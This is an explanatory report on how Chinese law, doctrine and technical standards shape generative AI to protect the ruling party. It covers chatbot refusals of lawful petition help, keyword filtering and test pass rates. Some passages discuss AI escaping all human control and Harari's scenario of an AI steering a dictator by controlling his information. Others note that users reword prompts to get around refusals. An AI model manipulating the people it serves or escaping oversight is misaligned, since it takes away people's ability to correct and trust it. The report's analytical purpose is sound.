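# Regime security and what authoritarian states fear from generative AI

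## What regime security means and what "uncontrolled AI" can refer to

Regime security is the safety of a ruling group's hold on power. Several governments regulate generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) partly to protect that hold, and China's rules are the fullest example. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an exchange that suggests what is at stake. Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, supplied a practical framework when asked to help organize a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When asked for the same help in Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user towards officially approved channels.

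The petition was peaceful and legal in both versions, and it put nobody's life or property at risk. If the refusal protects anyone, it protects the authorities who would have received the petition. The case is useful because it isolates the authorities' interest, which is usually mixed with others. The exchange cannot show why Kimi behaves this way. Its developer may have followed a rule or guessed at one, or the model may have picked up the habit from its training text.

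### Regime security, national security and public safety

The textbook chapter *Regime Security* defines regime security narrowly, as the safety of governing elites from violent challenges to their rule. Rulers can also lose power peacefully, through an election, a general strike or a split in the leadership, so a wider definition that covers any challenge to their rule fits AI rules better. National security is the safety of the country, above all its territory and independence. Public safety is the protection of people from harms such as crime, accidents and disease. A large terrorist attack can threaten all three at once, which is one reason governments seldom distinguish between them.

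In *The Insecurity Dilemma*, a volume on what were then called Third World states, Job (1992) describes authorities that define national security as the security of the regime and so set it against the demands of ethnic, social and religious groups.

An army strong enough to defend the country can also depose the president. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that a competent army also has less reason to fight for a dictator during a popular uprising, because it often survives a change of regime intact.

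Mali in 2012 shows the harm the conflict can do. As Islamist rebels advanced, soldiers complained openly that the government gave them too little to fight with. According to *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, critics blamed the shortage on President Amadou Toumani Touré's wish to stay in power. In March a mutiny turned into a coup and removed him anyway. The rebels went on to take nearly half the country before a French-led force intervened. The claim about Touré's motive remains an allegation. Touré had won elections, so the temptation is not limited to dictators. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) suggests, more tentatively, that policies meant to keep leaders in power also led to the repeated failures of the army in Zaire, a dictatorship.

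The same choice can arise on a small scale with a chatbot. If residents want to petition about a poisoned river, a chatbot that refuses to help them spares local officials some embarrassment but harms public safety.

### Political security and the core socialist values

Chinese official doctrine leaves little room for conflict between the regime's security and the nation's, because it counts the first as part of the second. "Political security" is the official term for protecting the leadership of the Communist Party and the socialist system. It is central to the "holistic" concept of national security, which Xi Jinping presented on 15 April 2014 to the first meeting of the National Security Commission, in a speech republished as *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021). Xi named eleven fields of security, including military, cultural, ecological and nuclear security. He described the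 people's security as the ultimate goal, political security as the "fundamental task" and economic security as the foundation. This nominally puts the people first, but Xi did not address what should happen if their security conflicts with the Party's rule.

The *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) wrote regime security into statute. Article 2 defines national security as the absence of danger to a list of interests, with the "national regime" first, ahead of sovereignty, territorial integrity and the welfare of the people. Other articles place national security work under Party leadership and direct the state to prevent and punish incitement to subversion. A call to end one-party rule can therefore be a national security matter under the law's literal terms, even if it involves no foreign power or violence. Blanchette's *Ideological Security as National Security*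 contrasts this with the United States and other democracies, where people still argue over what should count as a core national security concern.

The fear behind the concept is older than Xi. In *Total National Security Paradigm* (another English name for the holistic concept), the Center for Strategic Translation, an American project that translates Party documents, traces it to Mao Zedong's warnings about "peaceful evolution", by which he meant a Western plan to bring down communist states by encouraging revolution from within. Party leaders took the collapse of the Soviet Union as proof of what happens to a party that ignores the threat. In this view, domestic discontent and foreign hostility are hard to tell apart. Chatbots raise the same worry because they may answer a Chinese citizen's question with something they learned from foreign websites.

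The core socialist values supply the moral vocabulary. The Party first presented them in 2006, and Hu Jintao, then its outgoing leader, named all twelve in November 2012, as the *Full text of Hu's report at 18th Party Congress* (2012) records. The Center's glossary entry *Core Socialist Values* sorts them into three groups:

- for the nation: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony;
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law;
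- for the individual: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship.

The Party links these words to defending the socialist system, so a developer who relied on their dictionary meanings might wrongly conclude that a chatbot ought to help with a petition. Hu named the values in a passage about rallying the people under the banner of socialism, and the National Security Law pairs them with resisting harmful culture and holding the initiative in ideology. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to uphold the values in the same clause that bans incitement to overturn the socialist system.

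China's government lists democracy among its values and rejects the label "authoritarian". Its officials describe the system as a "whole-process people's democracy". We therefore need an outside measure, and a common one comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem calls a country a closed autocracy if its citizens cannot choose their chief executive or legislature in multiparty elections, and an electoral autocracy if it holds such elections without the freedoms that would make them fair. "Authoritarian" covers both classes. V-Dem classifies China as a closed autocracy and Russia as an electoral autocracy, and it also counts Vietnam and Iran as autocracies. The measure is based on elections and civil liberties rather than AI policy, so using it does not presuppose that these states regulate AI differently from others.

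### How developers train and filter a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from examples and has no stock of written answers that a censor could read beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect and clean an immense quantity of text from across the internet. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next word or fragment of a word in this text, absorbing facts, styles and opinions along the way. In post-training, developers give the model further examples of the answers they want, reward outputs that human raters prefer and penalise those that raters dislike. At this stage they can also teach it to refuse, that is, to state openly that it will not answer or help. Finally, they build the model into a product,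 where separate programs called filters can block a request before the model receives it or an answer before the user sees it.

Each stage gives a developer a chance to impose political limits, but none enforces them completely. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The training text is so large that nobody can remove every objectionable passage. Even if someone could, models invent statements that appear nowhere in their training data, so a harmless question can still produce a forbidden answer. Post-training is also unreliable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and users find wordings that get around a refusal.

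Chinese companies therefore add older tools on top. In five services (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen), Ablove and colleagues found blocking of users' requests, of the services' web searches and of finished answers. Some services produced part or all of an answer before replacing it with an error message. Checking every complete answer before showing it would avoid this but keep users waiting.

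Social media posts are easier to censor than a chatbot's answers. A post already exists, so the platform can compare it with a list of banned terms, hold it for review or delete it later. A chatbot's answer does not exist until somebody asks for it. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction on a model has to cover every possible phrasing of a request, whereas a platform deals with a fixed body of posts. The restriction also extends to help with everyday tasks such as drafting and translating, which platform censorship never touched. It is also harder for outsiders to study, because only the user who asked sees a refusal, while researchers can find and count deleted posts.

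A developer can restrict a model through filters on the company's servers or through post-training, which changes the model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. A downloaded copy runs without the company's filters but keeps the behavior it learned in post-training. The developer cannot recall the copy, and whoever runs it can remove safeguards more easily than a user of the company's website could. A government can therefore supervise a domestic chatbot service much more closely than it can supervise a model that people run on their own machines.

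### Four meanings of "uncontrolled AI"

Officials and researchers in many countries say that AI must stay under control. The phrase doesn't specify who might lose control, or of what. It can refer to at least four different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

"Uncontrolled AI" can refer to a model that generates content the state forbids. The provider has lost control of the output, even if nobody intended this. For example, a student might ask about a historical event and get an account that the model learned in pre-training. The Interim Measures list prohibited content and require providers that discover such content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

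Citizens may use the model to organize. In this case the model does what its user wants, and the state is worried about the user. The concern is collective-action potential, which is how far a message or request helps people organize, as opposed to stating an opinion. A request for a statement criticizing a policy has little of it, while a request for a plan to run a petition campaign against the same policy has a good deal. Chinese regulators were using a similar concept before anyone studied chatbot refusals, and the Interim Measures require a security assessment from services with "the capacity for social mobilization".

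AI may also be uncontrolled in the sense that foreigners own or steer the model. The Chinese government may consider even an accurate, obedient model uncontrolled if a company in California can alter it or switch it off. The National Security Law uses "controllable" in roughly this sense when it calls for indigenous, controllable technology in important fields. The Interim Measures also provide for technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. This concern is less specific to authoritarian states than the previous two, since democracies also worry about depending on a rival's technology.

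Finally, the model may escape all human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A ruling party would then lose control of the system along with everyone else.

Official warnings often combine several of these. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a list of six major AI risks. The first, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), was a direct threat to political, institutional and ideological security. Chen described "hostile forces" using generative AI to spread political rumors and stir up confrontation cheaply and in bulk. That covers forbidden speech and mobilization, and also foreign interference if the hostile forces are abroad. Chen also named two American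 models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in cyber capabilities, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. In *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the translator Cowhig (2026) sees in the ministry's warnings a similar fear that networks of persuasive, apparently human AI-generated voices could threaten the Party's governing position. Yet the state-run China Daily used the headline *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), which a foreign reader could easily take as a call to keep machines under human command.

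A model can be uncontrolled in one sense but not in another. One that helps a resident of Shanghai plan a petition may be entirely obedient to its user and easy for its developer to shut down, while one that recites the core socialist values correctly might still resist being switched off. Strict political filtering is therefore poor evidence either that a government has prepared for loss of control or that it doesn't care about it.

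### What a catastrophe list is

This ambiguity matters most when governments negotiate. A catastrophe list is a set of AI outcomes that several states agree they must prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a similar catalogue of risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. More than 30 countries and several international bodies nominated members of the report's advisory panel. But the catalogue is a scientific assessment and does not commit any government to preventing the outcomes it describes.

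Even bodies that broadly agree can use the same term differently. The Report uses "systemic risks" for the effects of AI spreading widely through society and the economy, such as disruption of the labour market. According to a footnote, the European Union's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A footnote can clear up such a difference between scientists and European lawmakers, but rival governments may have reason to leave one unresolved, because a vaguely worded statement is easier to sign.

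If two states promise to prevent "uncontrolled AI", one may mean a system that no human can stop and the other a chatbot that helps people organize. The second state could then present its censorship as compliance with the agreement, while the first would have no promise about the danger it feared. "Manipulation" carries the same risk, since one government may mean fraud or covert foreign propaganda and another any message that turns citizens against their rulers. A definition that specified who must keep control, and over which behavior of the system, would be harder to negotiate, but each side could tell what the other had promised.

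## What theories of authoritarian rule predict about generative AI

An authoritarian ruler can stay in power even if most of his subjects privately dislike him, as long as they do not act together. Social scientists studied this problem long before generative AI existed, and their work suggests which uses of it a ruler should fear and which he should welcome.

### Why coordination is more dangerous than criticism

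People under a repressive government have good reason to hide their opinions. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly professing support that one does not feel. When most people do this, each dissatisfied person sees an apparently loyal population and may conclude that a protest would fail.

A protest can correct that mistake. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's argument that people in East Germany commonly understood how widespread discontent was only after the public had demonstrated. Demonstrators risk arrest, so a march is better evidence of discontent than a private complaint. It also shows bystanders how many people they could join.

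Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that one person's willingness to join can determine how many others do. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. The two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 instead had a threshold of 2, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join.

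The general rule is short. If F(x) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the share that has joined by time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, meaning that the share of people willing to riot equals the share already rioting. The two crowds have almost identical thresholds, so even a secret police force that measured average discontent perfectly could not tell which would riot.

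Granovetter took thresholds as given, but information can change them. Suppose one of the two people with threshold 2 in the second crowd asks a chatbot how other residents feel, and learns that most share the grievance. This person's threshold falls to 1 because joining now seems less risky. That closes the gap in thresholds, and all 100 people riot. An answer that wrongly described the grievance as rare could have the opposite effect. If it raised one person's threshold in the first crowd from 50 to 51, the riot would stop at 50 people. The chatbot would not have criticized or praised the government in either case.

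A chatbot is in one respect less dangerous to a ruler than a demonstration. People at a demonstration see the same events and know that the others saw them too, whereas a chatbot's answer reaches a single user, who cannot tell what anyone else has heard. The chatbot becomes more dangerous when it drafts a leaflet or plans a meeting, because one user can then reach many others.

### What Chinese censors removed

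The best-known evidence that a government acts on this logic comes from King, Pan and Roberts (2013), *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, which compared two theories of censorship. If censors wanted to suppress criticism, they would remove posts that criticized the state. If they wanted to prevent collective action, they would remove posts about events that could bring people together outside government control, including those that supported the government.

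King and colleagues built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, and then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game, and analyzed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. A topic's apparent sensitivity made only a modest difference. Censors removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16 to 17% on the others.

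The events behind the posts explained far more. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion, traced each to a real event and sorted the events into five types. Two people applied the sorting rules independently and agreed on 86 of the 87. For each burst, the researchers compared the share of posts that censors removed during it with the share they removed at other times. On average, the share removed during a burst was 27 percentage points higher for events with collective-action potential, 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news.

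On a given topic, Chinese censors removed posts at about the same rate whether they praised or attacked the state. They removed about 80% of both critical and supportive posts about three events that could have led to collective action (Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition). For posts about the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices, the rate was about 10% for both kinds. Censors left up a post that called a city government shameless and its officials corrupt, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation rules. They also removed a false rumor that iodized salt protected people from radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds rushing to the shops.

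There were two exceptions. Censors removed pornography and criticism of themselves at high rates all the time, whatever else was happening.

The study could not count posts that people were too frightened to write or that automatic filters stopped before publication. It also did not examine arrests, so a critic whose post survived was not necessarily safe. It left out short-message services such as Weibo, and its posts date from Hu Jintao's time in office. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that Beijing's growing emphasis on social harmony and on protecting senior officials makes it harder to keep tolerating complaints. The finding is strong evidence of the censors' priorities in 2011 but weaker evidence of their priorities now.

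### The dictator's dilemma

Rulers have a practical reason to tolerate complaints, because they learn from them which officials are failing and which policies people resent. When the complaints stop, a ruler faces the dictator's dilemma, described by the economist Ronald Wintrobe. The more people fear him, the less he knows about what they think, and the more reason he has to be afraid. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist leader, who addressed a crowd that Party officials had assembled in Bucharest in late 1989. He was visibly shocked when the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

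To find out when Wintrobe's conclusion holds, Gehlbach and colleagues built a mathematical model. A ruler is popular with probability p. A popular ruler always sees public support, but an unpopular one also sees it with probability q, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend. Once the ruler has seen support, the probability that he really is popular is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose p is 0.3. In a mild regime where q is 0.1, cheering crowds raise p to about 0.81. In a harsh regime where q is 0.9, they raise it only to about 0.32, so the ruler learns almost nothing. His opponents see the same crowds and are equally unsure.

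The ruler must then decide whether to mobilize his security forces. Mobilizing is expensive and may be unnecessary, but he may lose office if he holds back. Repression also makes mobilization cheaper, because the forces are already on the payroll. In a mild regime, the opposition believes the public's show of support, so the ruler faces no dilemma. In a very harsh regime, he mobilizes regardless. At levels of repression between these, a ruler who was unlikely to be popular in the first place gambles that his support is genuine, and sometimes loses, as Ceaușescu did. More repression therefore doesn't always make a ruler less secure, contrary to what Wintrobe's formulation implies.

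Sergei Guriev, an economist, and Daniel Treisman, a political scientist, describe an "informational autocracy", or spin dictatorship, in which the ruler relies less on fear and survives mainly by convincing people that he governs well. A chatbot that accurately described a failed policy could hurt such a ruler even if nobody organized in response. Under this theory, rulers therefore have more reason to restrict criticism than they do under the coordination theory.

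Neither kind of ruler needs perfect censorship. Margaret Roberts, one of King's co-authors, argued in *Censored* (2018) that censorship can work through friction, because a little extra expense or effort deters most people even if determined ones get through. A chatbot's refusal can work the same way. Users may be able to rephrase the question or reach a foreign service, but many will give up. Researchers who trick a chatbot into answering show that the restriction can be bypassed, but it may still stop most users.

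### How AI could endanger an autocrat

A government cannot intimidate a language model as it can an editor, but it can punish the model's developer, who cannot fully predict the model's answers and so has an incentive to block too much. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, interviewed Roberts and the political scientist Jennifer Pan, another of King's co-authors. Pan recalled asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about a visit to the Great Wall. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the service deleted the whole conversation, including the information about the visit. Roberts suggested that AI could also do some of the work of the civil society groups that China has suppressed, such as searching government documents for evidence of corruption. Theories about crowds largely overlook the danger this poses to a regime, which is that one person could challenge an official without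 first organizing a group.

Repression can also damage the AI tools that governments use to carry it out. An automated censor learns from examples of forbidden speech, but frightened people produce few examples. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts 2023) examines how political control shapes the data on which AI depends. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes how Yang tested the idea on 10 million Weibo posts, using a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. More data from the same censored source barely helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped considerably, so a regime can improve its censorship by using uncensored speech that it blocks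 its own citizens from seeing.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Law (2026) is more doubtful about this remedy, because the puns and coded phrases on Chinese platforms may not resemble the way people write abroad. The two views are compatible if foreign data narrows the gap without closing it. The problem may also be smaller for large language models than for the system Yang tested, since their training text can include a lot of uncensored Chinese writing. New forms of protest would still be difficult to detect. In November 2022, demonstrators against China's pandemic restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a text filter to match.

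Farrell and colleagues extend the worry from censorship to government as a whole. If police train a system on arrest records to find dissidents, it will flag the groups they already suspect, and the resulting arrests will seem to confirm its accuracy. Democracies make such mistakes too, but their journalists, courts and protesters have a better chance of exposing them. In their example of bad data in China, local officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the poverty statistics, so the fault did not lie in an algorithm. Farrell later described the essay's bold arguments as plausibility claims and credited Yang with testing a similar one. But Yang's experiment concerned censorship, so the broader claim that AI will lead autocrats into worse policies remains largely untested.

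The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that a ruler could lose power to AI itself. A dictator who distrusts his subordinates may come to depend on an AI system for information, and whoever or whatever controls his information can steer his decisions. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a guide to Harari's 2024 book, relates this to past rulers whose subordinates isolated and controlled them. Harari calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". In an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president, by contrast, might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

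Much depends on whether a suspicious ruler would trust such a system, and he has some reason to. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator whose repression makes losing power worse for him, so he chooses loyal advisers over competent ones and makes worse decisions. An AI that seemed both loyal and competent would be tempting. He might instead play several systems off against one another, as rulers do with rival security agencies. Harari's historical comparison also can't show that an AI would seek power, only that a dictatorship would offer few obstacles if it did. Still, the argument gives a ruler who cares only about his own position a reason to fear loss of control in the strict sense.

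### How AI could strengthen an autocrat

In 2018, Farrell recounts, Harari had warned of the opposite danger, that AI could turn the concentration of information from a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships into a decisive advantage. Governments once had to recruit and supervise people to read posts and inform on their neighbors, and those people had their own interests. Roberts told Truex that machines could reduce governments' dependence on them.

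How much money generative AI would save the authorities on monitoring is unclear. Law reports that Chinese censorship still needs human reviewers for ambiguous cases. He also cites a Taiwanese defense institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. Pan points out that generative AI gives the authorities more text to monitor as well as a cheaper way to monitor it.

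A ruler might value AI's obedience more than the money it saves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people will be. AI would remove that restraint. It would also ease the old fear that the army will refuse to fire on a crowd or will turn on the ruler. This argument is mostly about the future, since people still have to arrest the protesters that software identifies.

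Pan and Roberts place different emphasis on AI's power to persuade. Roberts cited evidence that AI may write more persuasively than people do. Pan doubted that experimental results would carry over to ordinary life, where many sources compete for limited attention. Her objection seems weaker for a country that blocks foreign models and leaves most people with a few domestic ones. Pan herself said that whoever controlled a few dominant models would have a great deal of influence.

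Even when surveillance is cheap, a search for unknown opponents can flag far more innocent people than real threats, because real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99% accurate, it will catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. A stricter setting would flag fewer innocent people but miss more threats. Their conclusion that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic is too strong, because a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms, few enough for the police to check. Officials may also accept many false alarms. Pan argued that Chinese officials tolerate them to avoid missing a threat, although the anger they cause can accumulate.

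Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect, for example when a camera matches a face to a photograph on file. AI may therefore give a ruler considerable power over known dissidents but little ability to predict when previously obedient people will form a crowd.

### Four predictions

If the coordination theory is right, authoritarian governments and the developers they regulate should restrict help with organizing more than they restrict the expression of opinions. The clearest test is a rally in support of the government, which a censor has reason to object to if it fears independent organization but not if it only dislikes criticism. Liu and colleagues add that a developer that faces penalties for allowing too much, and gains nothing from the information in citizens' complaints, may be better off blocking criticism as well. Some refusals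 of harmless criticism would therefore fit the theory, but equal treatment of criticism and organizing would count against it.

These theories also predict tighter restrictions on domestic politics than on foreign politics, which seldom threatens the ruler. Kimi fits this pattern because it helped with a Canadian petition but not a Chinese one, whereas a model that was cautious about politics in general would refuse both. Governments may still restrict some foreign topics, because protests can spread across borders, as they did in the Arab Spring.

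These theories predict that an authoritarian government will block foreign models, or at least make them inconvenient to use, because it cannot correct their answers or punish their developers as easily as it can at home. The theory of friction implies that a partial block would be enough. Blocking alone is weak evidence of political fear, since a government may also want to protect domestic companies from competition. The evidence would be stronger if a government admitted foreign models once they followed its political rules, or blocked them where it had no domestic industry to protect.

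Finally, these theories predict that rulers will welcome surveillance that informs them without informing citizens about one another. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments already run opinion polls whose results only officials see. A chatbot could serve the same purpose if the authorities could read its logs, because people may ask in private what they would never post in public, at least until they suspect that someone is reading. Buying surveillance technology is weak evidence for the prediction, since many democracies buy it too. The prediction concerns who sees the results, so an authoritarian government would contradict it by regularly publishing its own measurements of public anger or letting citizens search the same data.

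## What Chinese law and technical standards require of generative AI

China's written rules are a first check on these predictions because they set out what developers must prevent and how they must prove they have done so. Seven agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the central text, the Interim Measures, in 2023. The Measures have only 24 articles, and technical standards supply most of the practical detail.

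### What the Interim Measures demand

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. In the translation held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This exemption is easier to explain if the government worried mainly about what the public might read than if it worried mainly about a model that could help build a weapon or escape human control, since a model can be dangerous in those ways before anyone releases it. The exemption also helps research, however, and that may be its whole purpose.

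Article 4 applies to users as well as providers. Its clause on the core socialist values bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also bans promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, as well as "fake and harmful information". The rest of the article covers discrimination, intellectual property, personal rights such as privacy, and accuracy. Article 9 holds providers responsible, as producers, for the content their models generate.

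Article 14 also requires providers to act against anyone they discover using their service for illegal activities. The measures range from a warning to ending the user's service, and the provider must keep the records and report to the authorities. Article 11 forbids providers from illegally disclosing users' inputs, but it doesn't prevent disclosure that another law requires. Because inciting subversion is a crime in China, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet against one-party rule may be creating evidence that the provider has to hand over.

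Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for social mobilization. The wording comes from older rules for internet services. The criterion is a service's possible influence on the public rather than its capacity for physical harm. A popular chatbot clearly qualifies, but a specialized tool for designing proteins might not, even though a malicious user could do more damage with it.

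Under Article 20, if a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC notifies other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it. As written, the trigger is the violation, not the service's nationality, so the article fits a political motive somewhat better than a wish to protect Chinese companies. Foreign companies can also complete the filing procedure. According to a headline listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), a report on new filings, Apple's AI service has completed its filing for tablets and laptops. This is weak evidence about foreign models because a foreign brand can run its service on a Chinese company's model.

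Article 21 refers regulators to existing statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, for penalties and sets no fines of its own. Where those statutes don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings and public criticism, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### What the government softened, and what it added

The CAC had published a stricter draft in April 2023, which DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

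| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Assessment before launch | Every generative AI product offered to the public | Only services that can shape opinion or mobilize people |
| Users' identity | Providers must require real identity information | No such clause |
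| Profiling of users from their inputs | Banned | No such ban |
| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, retrain with no fixed deadline, and report to the authorities |
| Users who break the law | Suspend or end the service | Warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records, and report to the authorities |
| Foreign services that break the rules | No separate clause | Technical measures against them |
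| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None |

No developer of a language model could keep a promise that all content will be true, and commentators had said so. In *Comparative analysis of the 'Interim Administrative Provisions'* (2023), Cai and Zhu, two lawyers at a Shanghai firm, describe the final text as more tolerant of immature services. They also point out that it requires providers to have a service agreement with registered users, which they can use to pass some of the legal risk to those users. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) attributed the loosening to the government's wish to compete for leadership in AI.

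The political clauses changed much less. The drafters removed a ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", which could have covered almost any bad news. But they added bans on content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, which are nearly as broad. They also added the duties to report to the authorities and the article on foreign services.

So the government gave way on demands that would have slowed the industry, and kept or strengthened those that help it control political content. This is better evidence of its priorities than the list of banned content, because competition with the United States gave it a reason to drop requirements it could do without. The evidence is limited because police can use reports about users against fraud as well as dissent, and because the real-name requirement survives in part through other Chinese rules that impose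 identity checks on some AI services.

### Building a chatbot under the national standard

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, turns "Uphold the core socialist values", an instruction too vague for an engineer to carry out, into quantities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published an English version as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, which in Chinese practice means that it is not binding by itself. According to its introduction, however, it supports filing and testing, so a company that needs to file would be unwise to ignore it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

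Before a Chinese company collects training data for a general-purpose chatbot, it must check a random sample from each source, such as a web domain, data supplier or public dataset. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company must not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection and then filters the remaining data.

The 5% limit applies to each source separately. A dissident news site would fail, while a huge foreign encyclopedia with a few hundred articles on banned subjects would probably pass, and the filters would then have to find those articles. The standard permits foreign data as long as the company combines it "reasonably" with domestic data. An assessor later checks at least 4,000 items of the filtered data by hand and expects 96% of them to be clean, so a sample of 4,000 can include 160 bad items. This tolerance is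 realistic, but it means a compliant model will have learned some of the content it must not repeat.

The standard defines bad material by a list of 31 risks in its Appendix A.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
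| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to mental health | 20 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Gross scientific errors, useless answers | 20 |

Most of the listed risks are ordinary harms that regulators in democracies also worry about. Even the eight risks under the core socialist values include terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which laws elsewhere also cover. The risks most closely tied to the Party's rule are incitement to subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and threats to national unity and social stability.

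The company also needs a keyword library of at least 10,000 terms, which it updates at least once a week. Each risk in the core socialist values group needs at least 200 keywords and each kind of discrimination at least 100, while copyright and privacy have no minimum. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses most of the list itself. The weekly update suits political censorship particularly well, because new events and new code words for them appear all the time.

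### What a 90% pass rate allows

Next, the start-up writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it refreshes every month. It puts at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, to the model and has people judge the answers. It then runs a second test of at least 1,000 questions, with the answers scored by software. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

The pass rate counts failures on all risks equally. Suppose the bank has exactly 2,000 questions and the company includes only the minimum of 50 for each core socialist values risk, or 400 in all. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of these. A model that gave a forbidden answer to half of them and made no other mistakes would have 100 failures and still pass. A regulator who cared only about political content would presumably have set a separate pass mark for it.

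The 10% allowance should not be read as tolerance for forbidden answers in everyday use. Developers write the test questions to provoke bad answers, and ordinary users ask such questions far less often. The standard also defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces before any further processing, so the 90% applies to raw output. The company can then filter that output before users see it.

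Because the tests focus on raw output, a company can't meet the pass rate with filters alone and must train the model itself to avoid forbidden content. If it then publishes the weights, that training also affects users in countries where the content is legal.

The test is also easier to pass than it appears. The company writes the questions, and the standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model but doesn't require different ones for the final test. A model could therefore do well because the company had already used the same questions to improve it.

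### Questions a model must refuse and questions it must answer

A company could avoid most forbidden answers by having its chatbot refuse all political questions. To prevent this, the standard's main text requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal and unhealthy information, and to answer all others. The start-up therefore writes two further banks of at least 500 questions each.

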